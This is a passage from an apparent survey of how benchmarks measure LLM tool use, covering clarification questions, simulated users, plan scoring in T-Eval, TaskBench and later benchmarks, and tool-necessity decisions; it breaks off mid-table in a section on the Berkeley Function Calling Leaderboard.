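Of the recent benchmarks on clarification in tool use, AppWorld-UL (Chen et al., ICML 2026) comes closest to separating misunderstanding from later mistakes. Chen and colleagues started with complete tasks in nine simulated apps, modelled on services such as Amazon and Spotify, with about 475 APIs. They then altered each task so that the agent needed something from the user. In some tasks they removed a detail. In others they made the goal impossible, for example by taking the requested size of a shirt out of stock, or raised the cost of an action so that the agent should seek approval first. Of the 516 tasks, 306 contain one alteration and 210 combine two or three.

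Chen and colleagues know exactly what they removed, so they can store it as a list of questions and answers. An LLM playing the user checks whether the agent's question matches an entry. If it does, the LLM gives the stored answer in natural language. Otherwise, it deflects with something like "Please decide it yourself". The software can then check whether the task succeeded and whether the agent asked for everything it needed. When a goal turns out to be impossible, the LLM supplies an alternative, and the tests apply to that instead.

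Claude Opus 4.7 did best, completing 48.6% of the tasks, but it completed only 35.7% of those that combined several alterations. GPT-5.5 completed 41.8% of the tasks. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the user's missing knowledge at the start, its success rate rose to 78.1%. The model and the underlying tasks were the same, so the rise is good evidence that dealing with the user caused much of the difficulty. Its failures on the remaining 22% of tasks must have other causes. The experiment doesn't show where the interaction went wrong, because a model given the answer in advance no longer has to notice the gap, phrase a question or act on the reply, and any of these could have been the obstacle.

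Other studies suggest that noticing missing information, or at least acting on it, is a large part of the problem. *AgentAbstain* cites an earlier benchmark, Noisy-ToolBench, in which models tended to make up missing arguments instead of asking. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models worked on workplace tasks with missing information and had a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of its 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 first asked about halfway through their actions, by which time an agent may already have acted on a wrong assumption.

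Newer models don't necessarily ask more clarifying questions, or ask about the right things. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for users with different habits. On its information tasks, where users left out the most, GPT-6 Astra asked in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model asked in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, only 24% were about something the user had omitted, while 53% were about something the user had already said. The rest were unrelated to any requirement.

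These figures matter for benchmarks that reward any clarifying question. *AM-Bench* (2026) does not simulate the user. If a model asks for clarification during a run, the benchmark gives that run the average result of three runs with complete information. This method takes few resources and is repeatable, but it assumes that the question would have elicited all the missing information. If three quarters of questions miss the omitted requirement, the method gives models too much credit.

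### WildToolBench and the limit of 15%

AppWorld-UL mostly tests how a model handles information the user has not given, while WildToolBench also tests whether it can use what the user said earlier. Yu, Liu and colleagues presented WildToolBench in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (ICLR 2026). In a large collection of real user logs, they identified three habits that earlier benchmarks had mostly neglected: users ask for several simple things in one request, leave out what the conversation has already established, and move freely between tasks, follow-up questions and chat.

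The benchmark contains 256 dialogues with four tasks each. LLMs playing the user and the assistant wrote the first drafts, and human experts chose among them, corrected the tool calls and made the users sound less orderly. For example, they shortened "What is the weather like in Shanghai today?" to "How about Shanghai?" when the user had just asked about Beijing. Nine experts worked on the data for a month. Only 62% of the data met their standard in the first round of checks, and they repeated the process until they found no more errors.

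Equal numbers of tasks need one tool call, several calls, a clarifying question or no tool. A model passes a task if its calls match the reference. For tasks with several calls, the experts marked which calls depend on others and a program listed every permissible order, so a model can use any of them. Task accuracy is the share of tasks passed. Session accuracy is the share of dialogues in which the model passes all four tasks.

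| Model | One call | Several calls | Clarification | No tool | All tasks | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 56.6% | 40.2% | 52.3% | 94.9% | 61.0% | 14.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60.2% | 43.8% | 41.8% | 80.5% | 56.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | 46.1% | 34.4% | 31.6% | 84.4% | 49.1% | 5.9% |
| xLAM-2-70B | 64.5% | 36.7% | 28.9% | 64.8% | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Hammer2.1-1.5B | 4.7% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 96.1% | 25.9% | 0.0% |

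None of the 57 models exceeded 15% session accuracy, which counts a dialogue as failed if the model gets any of its four tasks wrong. Gemini 2.0 Thinking passed 78%, 64%, 52% and 50% of the first, second, third and fourth tasks. If its errors were independent, it would complete 0.78 × 0.64 × 0.52 × 0.50 ≈ 13% of the dialogues, close to the actual 14.5%. Its task accuracy of 61% better reflects how often it responded correctly.

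Models were still weak at asking for clarification. Gemini 2.0 Thinking, the best model on those tasks, failed nearly half of them, and Yu and colleagues report that models often called a tool when they should have asked a question. Hammer2.1-1.5B, a small model trained for tool use, did almost perfectly on tasks that needed no tool and failed nearly all the others. As with Mistral 7B in ToolSandbox, a model that rarely calls tools will score well on tasks where it shouldn't call any.

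Two further analyses deal with intent directly. One compares three ways a user's message can rely on information from earlier in the conversation. Models did best when the message left out a recent detail or referred to something with a pronoun. They did worst when the missing detail was more than two turns back, and no model reached 50% accuracy on those cases. But these cases can only occur late in a dialogue, where accuracy was lower in general, so distance may not explain the whole difference.

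The other analysis counts how often the type of task changes within a dialogue. Accuracy fell by up to 30% as the changes became more frequent. Yu and colleagues suggest that models tend to repeat their previous kind of response, such as calling another tool because they have just called one. They also acknowledge that dialogues with many changes contain harder tasks. A stricter experiment would control for this by presenting the same tasks in a different order. These results are also little evidence of how well models cope when a user revises a request, because a user who moves from a weather question to small talk hasn't withdrawn anything.

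Some failures may have nothing to do with intent. Redundant calls made up 32% of GPT-5's errors, the largest category for that model. An extra call can mean that the model lost track of the conversation, but it can also be a harmless check that isn't in the reference.

The project page for *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* lists the same 57 models, the newest from 2025. The 15% limit therefore describes that generation and may not hold for the models of late 2026.

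### Errors by simulated users

WildToolBench stores its users' messages in advance. This makes the test repeatable, but if the model asks a question that nobody foresaw, the stored messages won't contain an answer. Chen and colleagues make this criticism of the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which inserts fixed messages at fixed points. A simulated user can respond to whatever the model asks, but it can also give a wrong answer, and the benchmark then counts the resulting failure against the model being tested.

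ToolSandbox shows that a user simulator makes fewer errors when its instructions are more detailed. When GPT-4o simulated the user with only the user's goal, it invented information in 12.4% of conversations and failed to follow its instructions in 6.2%. Adding the knowledge boundary and the sample dialogues reduced these rates to 7.0% and 0.8%. In one of the failures, the user wanted to postpone a reminder, and when the model asked which one, the simulator invented a doctor's appointment. A model that then searched for the appointment would have failed the task even though it had understood the simulator correctly.

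Later measurements are less reassuring. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark modelled on the customer-service tests of τ-bench, used an LLM judge to look for errors by the simulated user. With GLM-5.2 as both agent and user, the judge found at least one error in 62.8% of conversations, and one serious enough to affect the result in 23.9%. With Qwen3.5 as the user, serious errors occurred in 50.0% of conversations. The distinction between serious and harmless errors, which *τ²-Bench* (2025) also made in its manual checks, matters because most errors don't change the outcome. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78% of the simulated user's answers added details that were not in the task, but only 9% contradicted it. Cases with a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others.

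Even a simulator that makes no factual errors may behave unlike a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people, using the same 165 τ-bench tasks and the same agent. The simulators were more cooperative than the people and more like one another. They gave more information at the start and objected less when things went wrong. This is a serious fault in a test of intent comprehension, because a user who volunteers the details leaves the model with less to work out.

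The usual defence of simulated users is that they make tests with many turns fast, cheap and repeatable, and that their errors affect all models alike. ToolSandbox gives this some support: its simulated user had a total error rate of about 8% whether the agent was GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Gemini 1.5 Pro. Equal error rates should keep a comparison roughly fair even if they lower every score. But *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept the agent fixed and found that the agent's results on τ-bench depended on which model played the user, so scores obtained with different simulators aren't comparable. Bias towards one agent would be worse, and harder to detect. When *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) made a simulated user give one agent more favourable feedback, the scores and ranks shifted, but none of the four existing sets of simulator checks it tried detected the bias.

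Tighter scripts make simulated users more reliable. *COMPASS* (2025) controls when its simulated user reveals each constraint, and in a sample of 45 conversations, human reviewers found errors in 4% of these revelations and 0.5% of the user's feedback. Such a user is reliable enough to show whether a model asks for a particular missing detail. Only tests with people can show whether the model would also understand an impatient customer who answers a different question from the one it asked.

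## Planning the steps

Planning means deciding which steps a request needs and in what order. In the gold-and-shares request, the calculation has to come last because it uses the results of all three look-ups (gold price, share price and exchange rate). The model can do the look-ups in any order and still reach the same total.

A benchmark that accepts only one stored sequence would pass one of these six plans and fail the other five. Longer requests make this worse, since five independent look-ups can come in 120 orders. Some benchmarks still compare the plan with a reference sequence but give partial credit. Others compare which steps depend on which, and ignore any order that makes no difference. An LLM judge can also assess the plan. More recent benchmarks often infer how well the model planned from the calls it made or the result it reached, without examining a written plan.

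### Partial credit in T-Eval

*T-Eval* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023) divides tool use into six abilities and tests each one separately. The benchmark has 15 tools. GPT-3.5 wrote the requests, GPT-4 refined them, and several copies of GPT-3.5 with different roles worked out the solutions. Human reviewers kept 553 of the 1,500 results. The solutions average 5.8 tool calls, and splitting them produced 23,305 test cases.

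| Sub-test | What the model receives | What it has to produce | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The request and the tools | The full list of calls | 553 |
| Reason | The same, plus the correct steps so far | The next thought | 6,426 |
| Retrieve | The same, plus the correct steps so far | The name of the next tool | 6,426 |
| Understand | The same, plus the correct steps so far | The arguments of the next call | 6,753 |
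| Instruct | A tool and its arguments | A call in the required format | 2,660 |
| Review | The goal of a call and the tool's response | Whether the call succeeded and, if not, what went wrong | 487 |

Supplying the correct steps so far keeps an early mistake from spoiling everything that follows, as LLaMA-2-chat-70B's formatting errors did in ToolEyes. Only the plan sub-test requires the model to lay out the whole solution, which it does before any tool runs. The software then scores the plan in four steps:

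1. It rates the similarity of every planned call to every reference call. The tool's name counts for 75% of the rating and the arguments for 25%.
2. It pairs up calls whose similarity is above 0.7, using each call at most once.
3. It finds the longest series of paired calls that is in the same order as in the reference. Other calls may stand in between. The length of this series is l.
4. It divides l by the number of planned calls to get the precision p, and by the number of reference calls to get the recall r. The plan score is 2pr / (p + r).

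Suppose a calculator tool does the arithmetic in the gold request, so that the reference has four calls: gold, share, exchange rate, calculation. If a model looks up the share price before the gold price, three of its calls are in the reference order, because the remaining calls match that order when either swapped call is left out. Precision and recall are both 3/4, so the score is 0.75. If the model makes the three look-ups in reverse, only one of them and the calculation are in order, and the score is 0.5. Of the six valid orders for the look-ups, one scores 1, four score 0.75 and one scores 0.5.

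This is milder than rejecting five of the six, but some plans that can't work score as high as valid ones, or higher. A plan that omits the exchange rate has a precision of 1 and a recall of 3/4, which gives 0.86. It can't produce a total in yuan, yet it scores higher than every valid order except the reference. A plan that puts the calculation first, before its inputs are available, scores 0.75.

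Wrong arguments hardly affect the score. The right tool name contributes 0.75 to the similarity, which is above the threshold of 0.7, so a plan that wrongly looks up silver with the metals tool would normally count as correct. That is reasonable in a test of planning, since the understand sub-test scores the arguments separately.

The penalty for reordering probably matters less in practice than the following example suggests. In one of T-Eval's requests, a researcher wants to find and review properties in Berlin, then find articles on solar energy and get their details. The two halves are independent, but if each took four calls, a model that started with the articles would score only 0.5. However, the request mentions the properties first, so a model would probably start with them.

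Chen and colleagues tested 20 models in December 2023. Each wrote its plans once as plain text and once in JSON, a strict format that programs use to exchange data.

| Model | Plan score, plain text | Plan score, JSON |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.9 | 86.7 |
| Claude 2 | 87.1 | 84.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 86.6 | 86.6 |
| Qwen-72B | 85.1 | 73.4 |
| WizardLM-70B | 81.5 | 42.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 47.0 | 9.1 |

The top three models scored almost the same, and GPT-3.5 may have had a small advantage because its own solutions served as references. The differences between the two columns are more informative. On the same requests, WizardLM-70B lost nearly half its score when it had to write in JSON, so its JSON score is a poor measure of how well it could plan.

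These results are out of date. *ToLeaP* (2025) ran T-Eval on later models, and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, with 3 billion parameters, scored 81.2 on planning in JSON, well above the much larger Qwen-72B of 2023. The same study gave LLaMA-2-7B 37.7 for plans in plain text, about nine points less than Chen and colleagues had found, although the two studies' JSON scores agreed. A difference of a few points between scores from different papers therefore means little.

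### Comparing dependencies in TaskBench

*TaskBench* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem of order by treating a plan as a graph. Each tool is a point, and a link between two tools shows that one needs the other's output. The gold request has four tools and three links, one from each look-up to the calculation. All six valid orders have the same graph, so a comparison of graphs accepts all of them.

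TaskBench scores tools and links separately, combining precision and recall with T-Eval's formula for each. A tool counts if it appears in the reference, and a link counts only if the tools at both ends are correct. For plans that form a simple chain, TaskBench also reports how many changes would turn the model's sequence into the reference.

The next table shows the methods applied to five plans for the gold request. In the plan that starts with the calculation, the links are assumed to run from the calculation to the look-ups.

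| Plan | Can it work? | Exact sequence | T-Eval | TaskBench tools | TaskBench links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, share, rate, calculation (reference) | Yes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Share, gold, rate, calculation | Yes | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rate, share, gold, calculation | Yes | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Calculation, gold, share, rate | No | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Gold, share, calculation | No | 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

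The link score separates the valid plans from the others, but the plan without an exchange rate still gets 0.80. No partial score can show that leaving out the rate makes the answer useless.

A graph only helps if its links stand for real dependencies, and in part of TaskBench they don't. In two of the benchmark's three tool sets, those for AI models and for multimedia, Shen and colleagues linked two tools only if the output of one was the right type of input for the other. The third set contains 40 everyday services, such as shopping and web search, and links every possible ordered pair of them, which makes 40 × 39 = 1,560 links. A link in this set records only that one tool comes after another. If the gold request belonged to this set and had the reference chain gold → share → rate → calculation, swapping the first two look-ups would leave one of the three links intact, and the link score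 would fall to 0.33.

Shen and colleagues created the 17,331 tasks by taking small pieces of a tool graph, with up to ten tools each, and having GPT-4 write requests that would need those tools. Three experts rated 50 of the requests for naturalness and gave them an average of 3.89 out of 5. Requests that GPT-4 wrote without seeing the dependencies between tools averaged 3.44, so seeing them seems to have made the requests more natural.

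| Tool set | GPT-4, tools | GPT-4, links | Llama-2-13B, tools | Llama-2-13B, links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 81.5% | 54.7% | 48.5% | 7.3% |
| Multimedia | 90.9% | 69.3% | 43.9% | 1.6% |
| Everyday services | 96.9% | 80.5% | 55.8% | 17.0% |

Every model scored lower on links than on tools, and Shen and colleagues concluded that understanding how tools relate is harder than identifying them. Part of the gap is expected, because a link needs two correct tools. If GPT-4's errors on the AI-model tools were independent, its tool score of 81.5% would give a link score of about 0.815² ≈ 66%, even with no errors in connecting the tools. Its actual link score was 54.7%, so GPT-4 did have some trouble with the connections, but less than the 27-point gap suggests. For Llama-2-13B, the same estimate gives 24% and the actual score was 7.3%, which is much stronger evidence of trouble with connections.

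TaskBench also scores the model's written breakdown of the request by how many words and phrases its steps share with the reference steps, so a correct step worded differently loses marks. The scores for tools and links are a better guide to planning.

### Judging a plan before the tools appear

T-Eval and TaskBench both started from a set of tools and generated requests to suit them. Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Planning, Creation, Usage*, objected that such requests may not reflect what people want, and that a plan shouldn't depend on which tools exist. For their benchmark, UltraTool, experts in more than 20 domains supplied complex requests from real use, which GPT-4 then varied and made harder. The model being tested has to write a plan in ordinary language before it sees any tools. This removes a strong hint, since a list with a metals tool, a share-price tool and a currency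 tool would reveal most of the plan for the gold request.

GPT-4 judges each plan by comparing it with a reference plan. It gives marks from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness, executability, syntax, structure and efficiency, along with an overall mark. ToolEyes instead has the judge rate the thoughts that a model wrote during the task, without a reference. A sensible judge would accept all six orders of the steps in the gold request and object to a plan without an exchange rate. But the judge's mark can't be calculated in advance, unlike a score from T-Eval's formula.

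Huang and colleagues tested planning separately from the rest of tool use. They gave the model the correct plan when testing whether it could tell if a step needs a tool, choose the right tool and provide its arguments, so poor planning couldn't lower those scores. The benchmark only describes the tools and never runs them.

On the English version, the 14 models scored between 60.2% and 74.1% for planning, but between 0.7% and 79.3% for choosing the right tools throughout a plan. LLaMA-2-7B scored 65.4% for planning and less than 4% on every other measure. Format explains some of this, because the plan could be plain text while all the other tests required JSON. The judge may also have scored fluent writing too highly. Huang and colleagues found that smaller models' plans were grammatical but clearly weaker on the other five criteria, which LLaMA-2-7B's planning score doesn't show.

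Human experts rated 140 of the outputs on the same criteria, and their scores correlated closely with GPT-4's. As with the human check in ToolEyes, this supports the ranking of the models more than the size of the gaps between them. GPT-4 also drafted the reference plans, which experts then corrected, and it ranked first in the evaluation it judged. Its lead in English over Qwen-72B, which scored 72.9%, was too small to be strong evidence that it plans better.

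*Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (2026) gives the judge narrower questions. Each step of a plan names its tool and lists the steps it depends on, and the judge compares the plan with the best possible one. For example, the judge decides whether the tool chosen for a step could carry out that step's instruction. A person can check the answer to such a question more easily than a mark out of ten for structure.

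### Longer chains and less explicit requests

Recent benchmarks make planning harder by requiring more calls, adding more tools or stating the task less directly. *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) varies both the number of calls and the wording of the task. It has 1,228 working tools in ten domains, and its tasks need from three to more than ten calls. Some tasks are parallel, with independent calls, and others are sequential, with each call needing something from the one before it.

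Every parallel task comes in two versions with the same reference calls. The simple version states what the user needs, such as sorting hotels by review score. The hard version hints at it with a phrase like "hotels with good record". There are 2,000 simple requests, 2,000 hard ones and 1,870 for sequential tasks.

The main score, exact match, is the share of tasks in which the model calls exactly the tools in the reference. He and colleagues store the calls of a parallel task as an unordered set, so the three calls in the gold request would pass in any order if the model did the arithmetic itself. If the model used a calculator tool instead, the request would fit neither type, because three independent calls would feed into a fourth. He and colleagues leave such mixed structures to future work.

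| Model | Parallel, simple wording | Parallel, hard wording | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 44.2% | 80.7% |
| Claude 4 | 84.6% | 44.5% | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83.3% | 43.9% | 82.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 81.5% | 32.1% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 81.7% | 15.5% | 69.3% |

For most of these models, dependencies between calls made little difference to the score, while indirect wording cut it by about half or more. The two parallel versions differed only in wording, so the drop came from failing to work out what the user wanted or which tools would provide it. It is little evidence of how well the models can put steps in order. The comparison with sequential tasks is less exact because the tasks themselves differ.

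Scores also fell as the number of tools grew, most steeply between three and five. He and colleagues see this as a sign that models struggle with longer tasks. But some decline is inevitable with exact match. A model that gets each tool right 95% of the time would complete 86% of tasks with three tools, 77% with five and 60% with ten, even if the last step were as easy as the first. Only a faster decline would show that length itself is a problem.

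He et al. removed tools with duplicate functions so that each task would have only one correct set. Even so, GPT-5 mini answered 38.0% of the hard requests correctly but used exactly the reference tools for only 15.5%. For at least 22.5% of the hard requests, it reached a correct answer with a different set of tools. It may have found another valid set, made harmless extra calls or supplied part of the answer without a tool. Exact match counts all of these as failures.

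Designers built the sequential tasks by matching each call's output to the next call's input. One chain of seven calls takes a word from the title of a talk, looks it up in a slang dictionary, translates it into Turkish and then looks up the Turkish meaning in the slang dictionary. It is hard to imagine a user who wants this. A model could hardly infer these steps from a goal, so the request has to spell them out, and the task tests whether the model can follow instructions.

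*Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025) presents FuncBenchGen, a system that generates new multi-step tasks of adjustable complexity. Because the tasks are new, they can't have been in a model's training data, as tasks from published benchmarks may have been. Models designed to reason at length did much better than general-purpose models. Irrelevant functions and long series of calls made tasks harder, and even GPT-5 struggled with the longer series. FuncBenchGen doesn't yet include conditions or repetition, so it leaves out plans such as "if the shirt is sold out, cancel the exchange", in which the right next step depends on an earlier result.

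### Accepting any route that works

A benchmark can also allow for several valid plans by checking only the final result. In *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) take this approach with SLATE, a benchmark with 1,000 tools for online shops. A task counts as solved if the final state matches the reference, even if the model used different tools to reach it. The researchers warn that earlier evaluations of whole plans, many of which relied on LLM judges, may penalise harmless extra calls or a different order that works equally well.

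The tools are simulated with a table of stored results, which Claude 3.7 generated along with the tasks and plans. The simulator returns a stored result if the model's call matches one in the reference solution, allowing for differences such as the format of a date. Otherwise it returns an uninformative reply. All six orders of the gold request would work, because each look-up would return the same value whenever the model made it. A route through different tools is less certain to work, because if the model tried to look up the gold price with a tool that isn't in the reference, the simulator would apparently have nothing useful to return.

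SLATE also tests the execution of plans more than their creation. In the search method that Wei and colleagues propose, the model follows a fixed plan and chooses a tool for each step. In their experiments, models had difficulty correcting themselves when they were told only that an attempt had failed. Access to earlier calls and results helped the models choose tools and arguments, but helped much less with deciding whether a step needed a tool.

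*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) requires the model to work out the steps itself. It has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools, and the model sees none of the tools at the start. At each turn, the model can search for tools, call one it has found or give its final answer, with a limit of 100 turns. The shortest solution to a task takes between five and nine calls.

In one task, the user gives a shipment number and a customer's name and asks when a refund was completed. The model has to get from the shipment to the order, then to the return request, the internal review, the refund and finally the completion time. The user mentions none of these intermediate records. A model can search forwards from the shipment number, backwards from the refund time, or for a tool that connects two points in the middle.

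Liu and colleagues defined every tool by the types of information it takes and returns, so a program can list all the call sequences that lead from the starting information to the answer. Any of these sequences counts as correct. To discourage guessing, the software also checks that the final answer comes from a valid tool result.

The benchmark can also block some of the routes while leaving at least one open. When a model searches for a blocked tool, it receives a substitute that returns an error, gives a useless value such as "tuna" for the status of a refund, or does a similar but different task, such as reporting the status of the order. With no routes blocked, GPT-5.4 solved 51.90% of the tasks. Its accuracy fell to around 30% when only one route was left, and to 11.36% when that route was the longest. Models had the most trouble when a tool failed without an error message or when the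 alternative route was longer.

These drops are good evidence that GPT-5.4 was poor at changing its plan, because the underlying tasks stayed the same. But a score for the whole task can't show whether the model failed to notice the useless value, stopped searching too early or never found the longer route.

### When the success rule measures the wording

Even when a benchmark checks only the result, what counts as success can be disputed. The original rule in PlanBench-XL failed any answer that contained a value from the substitute for a blocked tool. This rule catches a model that has been misled into reporting "tuna" as the status of a refund, but it also fails a model that mentions the value to warn the user about it.

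Mazhar, Maekawa and Bhutani (2026), in *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively*, found that GLM-5.3-Flash frequently gave the correct answer and explained that it had come across misleading values on the way. GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave only the answer. Under the original rule, GLM-5.3-Flash would have failed tasks it had solved because of how it reported them. Mazhar and colleagues therefore dropped this condition and counted a model as successful if its answer contained the correct value and it had called all the tools on at least one valid route.

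The new rule has a weakness, because an answer that gives both the right value and a wrong one, without saying which is right, could also pass. It still treats the three models more equally. Because the rule changed, scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

Mazhar and colleagues used the benchmark to test BRIA, a method that tries competing tools separately and keeps only the useful results. They ran it on 75 of the tasks and added 232 tools from another benchmark. For comparison, they gave ordinary agents the right tools from the start, either alone or with three misleading substitutes for each tool.

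| Tools available | GPT-6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the right tools | 76.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| The right tools and misleading substitutes | 48.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% |
| A search among 1,897 tools, with BRIA | 22.7% | 37.3% | 38.7% |

Two of the three models solved every task when given a short list of the right tools, so they could put the calls in order. They may still have weaknesses in planning, because the list gives away many of the steps, as in the gold request. Without it, a model has to work out that it needs, for example, the internal review of a return. The third model, GPT-6 Luna, failed 18 of the 75 tasks even with the list. In 15 of them, it gave up because it concluded that no tool could complete the chain, although all the necessary tools were available.

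Mazhar and colleagues also ran BRIA on all 327 tasks for GPT-6 Luna. Its searches found all the tools for a valid route in only 83 of them. When it had those tools, it answered correctly 81.9% of the time. Most of its failures on this test of planning therefore occurred in tasks where it never found all the tools it needed.

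## Choosing tools and filling in arguments

At each step of a plan, a model has to decide whether it needs a tool, which one to use and what arguments to give it. These decisions are fairly easy for the price of gold. The model needs a tool because its training data can't contain today's price, the metals tool is the obvious choice, and the arguments are "XAU" and "USD". Whether it needs a tool for the multiplication at the end is less clear, because some models can multiply reliably without a calculator and others can't.

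### Deciding whether to use a tool

*MetaTool Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tests the decision to use a tool separately from the choice of tool. The model reads a request and answers only "yes" or "no" to whether it needs a tool. The test has 1,040 requests, according to *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (2025). Those that need a tool come from MetaTool's own collection. The others come from existing sets of instructions and common-sense questions, and people checked that a model could answer them unaided.

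Huang and colleagues tested eight models, with and without five worked examples. They reported accuracy and F1, which combines precision and recall using the same formula as T-Eval's plan score.

| Model | Accuracy, no examples | Accuracy, five examples | F1, no examples | F1, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 74.9% | 79.7% | 77.8% | 81.9% |
| Vicuna-33B | 65.1% | 61.6% | 53.5% | 69.1% |
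| Vicuna-13B | 61.2% | 55.2% | 42.2% | 68.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 53.9% | 50.4% | 65.0% | 66.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 51.9% | 57.9% | 11.5% | 54.3% |

Judging by the published figures, about half the requests needed a tool. A model that always answered "yes" would therefore have a precision of about 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 67%. Llama-2-7B did almost exactly this when given examples. Huang and colleagues concluded from the rise in F1 that examples generally help, but accuracy fell for four of the eight models. Those four mostly became more likely to answer "yes", so accuracy is the better measure here.

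A more basic problem is that MetaTool gives a request the same label for every model, although a strong model may not need a calculator where a weak one does. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines need separately for each model. The researchers had each model attempt every question ten times without tools. If a model failed at least once, they counted it as needing a tool for that question. They then offered the model a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether it called the tool.

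They used four small open models, 4,000 arithmetic problems and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability. These are the results for arithmetic:

| Model | Needed a tool | Needed it but didn't call | Called without needing it | Total mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5% | 3.5% | 38.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 20.9% | 14.5% | 12.0% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.6% | 30.1% | 8.4% | 38.5% |
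| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.1% | 39.0% | 15.0% | 54.0% |

On TruthfulQA the mismatch was between 30.8% and 41.8%. These rates are high, but needless and skipped calls count equally toward them. If Qwen3-8B had never called the calculator, its mismatch on arithmetic would have been only 14.5%. In seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset, never calling a tool would have given a lower mismatch than the model's own decisions. Yet a skipped call can produce a wrong answer, which is worse than the little time a needless calculator call takes. ToolFailBench, another benchmark, tests for skipped and needless calls separately.

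Cheng and colleagues also examined whether the models failed to recognise the need for a tool or failed to act on it. They trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to predict from the question whether the model needed a tool. In most of the mismatches in the two larger models, the probe predicted correctly but the model did the opposite, which Cheng and colleagues call a "knowing-doing gap".

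"Knowing" may be too strong a word. The probe learned from the correct labels, so its success shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it to decide whether to call a tool. A further experiment gives a better idea of how good the information is. On questions the probe had not seen in training, Cheng and colleagues forced the model to call a tool when the probe predicted a need and prevented a call when it didn't, so any remaining mismatch was the probe's error. For Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic, the mismatch fell from 37.8% to 14.8%, far below the roughly 41% that never calling a tool would have produced. For Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, it fell from 30.5% to 19.9%, but never calling a tool would have lowered it to about 26%. The evidence for a gap between knowing and doing is therefore much stronger for Llama on arithmetic than for Qwen on TruthfulQA.

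### Picking a tool from a list

MetaTool tests how well a model chooses tools in four ways. In each, the model receives a request and a list of tools with their descriptions, and its score is the share of requests for which it makes exactly the right choice.

| Test | Tools on the list | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|
| Similar choices | The right tool and those with the most similar descriptions | The right tool |
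| Specific scenarios | The most popular tools, or tools for a group such as students or software engineers | The right tool |
| Reliability | Unrelated tools only | None |
| Several tools | Two right tools and some unrelated ones | Both right tools |

The reliability test was the hardest for nearly every model. Huang and colleagues removed the right tool and the tools most similar to it, so the correct reply was that none of the listed tools would work. Without examples in the prompt, ChatGPT gave this reply for 50.4% of requests, and none of the other seven models did so for more than 7%. Instead, they picked an irrelevant tool or made up one that wasn't on the list. Vicuna-7B had the best score for telling similar tools apart (73.5%) but scored only 1.5% on the reliability test. *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* also includes cases with missing tools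 in the earlier yes-or-no decision about whether to use a tool.

Scores also depended on how Huang and colleagues worded the instructions. When Vicuna-33B could choose up to two tools, it chose both correct tools in 48.7% of cases and stopped after one correct tool in another 48.5%. When the instructions required two tools, it chose both correctly 91.2% of the time. The model could evidently identify the right tools but often failed to infer that the request needed a second one, which is closer to a planning error than a selection error.

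Models also chose more accurately when tool descriptions were longer. When GPT-4 rewrote the descriptions, Vicuna-33B's score rose by 14.5 points and ChatGLM2's fell by 10.9, while the average over all eight models hardly changed. Rewording tool descriptions could therefore change how models rank on tool selection.

### Comparing a call with accepted values

MetaTool stops at the name of the tool. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, or BFCL, also checks the arguments. According to Summify's summary of a talk about the project, the first version appeared in March 2024 with 2,000 sets of questions, functions and answers. The later paper, *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025), describes a method of checking calls that doesn't need to run them and can therefore cover thousands of functions. It works roughly as follows:

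1. The model receives a question and one or more schemas, and writes a call.
2. Software parses the call into an abstract syntax tree, a structure that separates the function's name, the names of the arguments and their values. A call that the software can't parse fails.
3. The software compares the function and argument names with the reference.
4. It compares each value with the values that the reference accepts for that argument. Some arguments have several, and any of them will do.

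Suppose the metals tool is a function called `metal_price`, and the reference accepts only "XAU" for `symbols` and only "USD" for `base`. The table compares this method with a simpler one that requires the text of the call to match a stored call exactly.

| Call | Useful for the request? | Identical text | Syntax tree |
|---|---|---|---|
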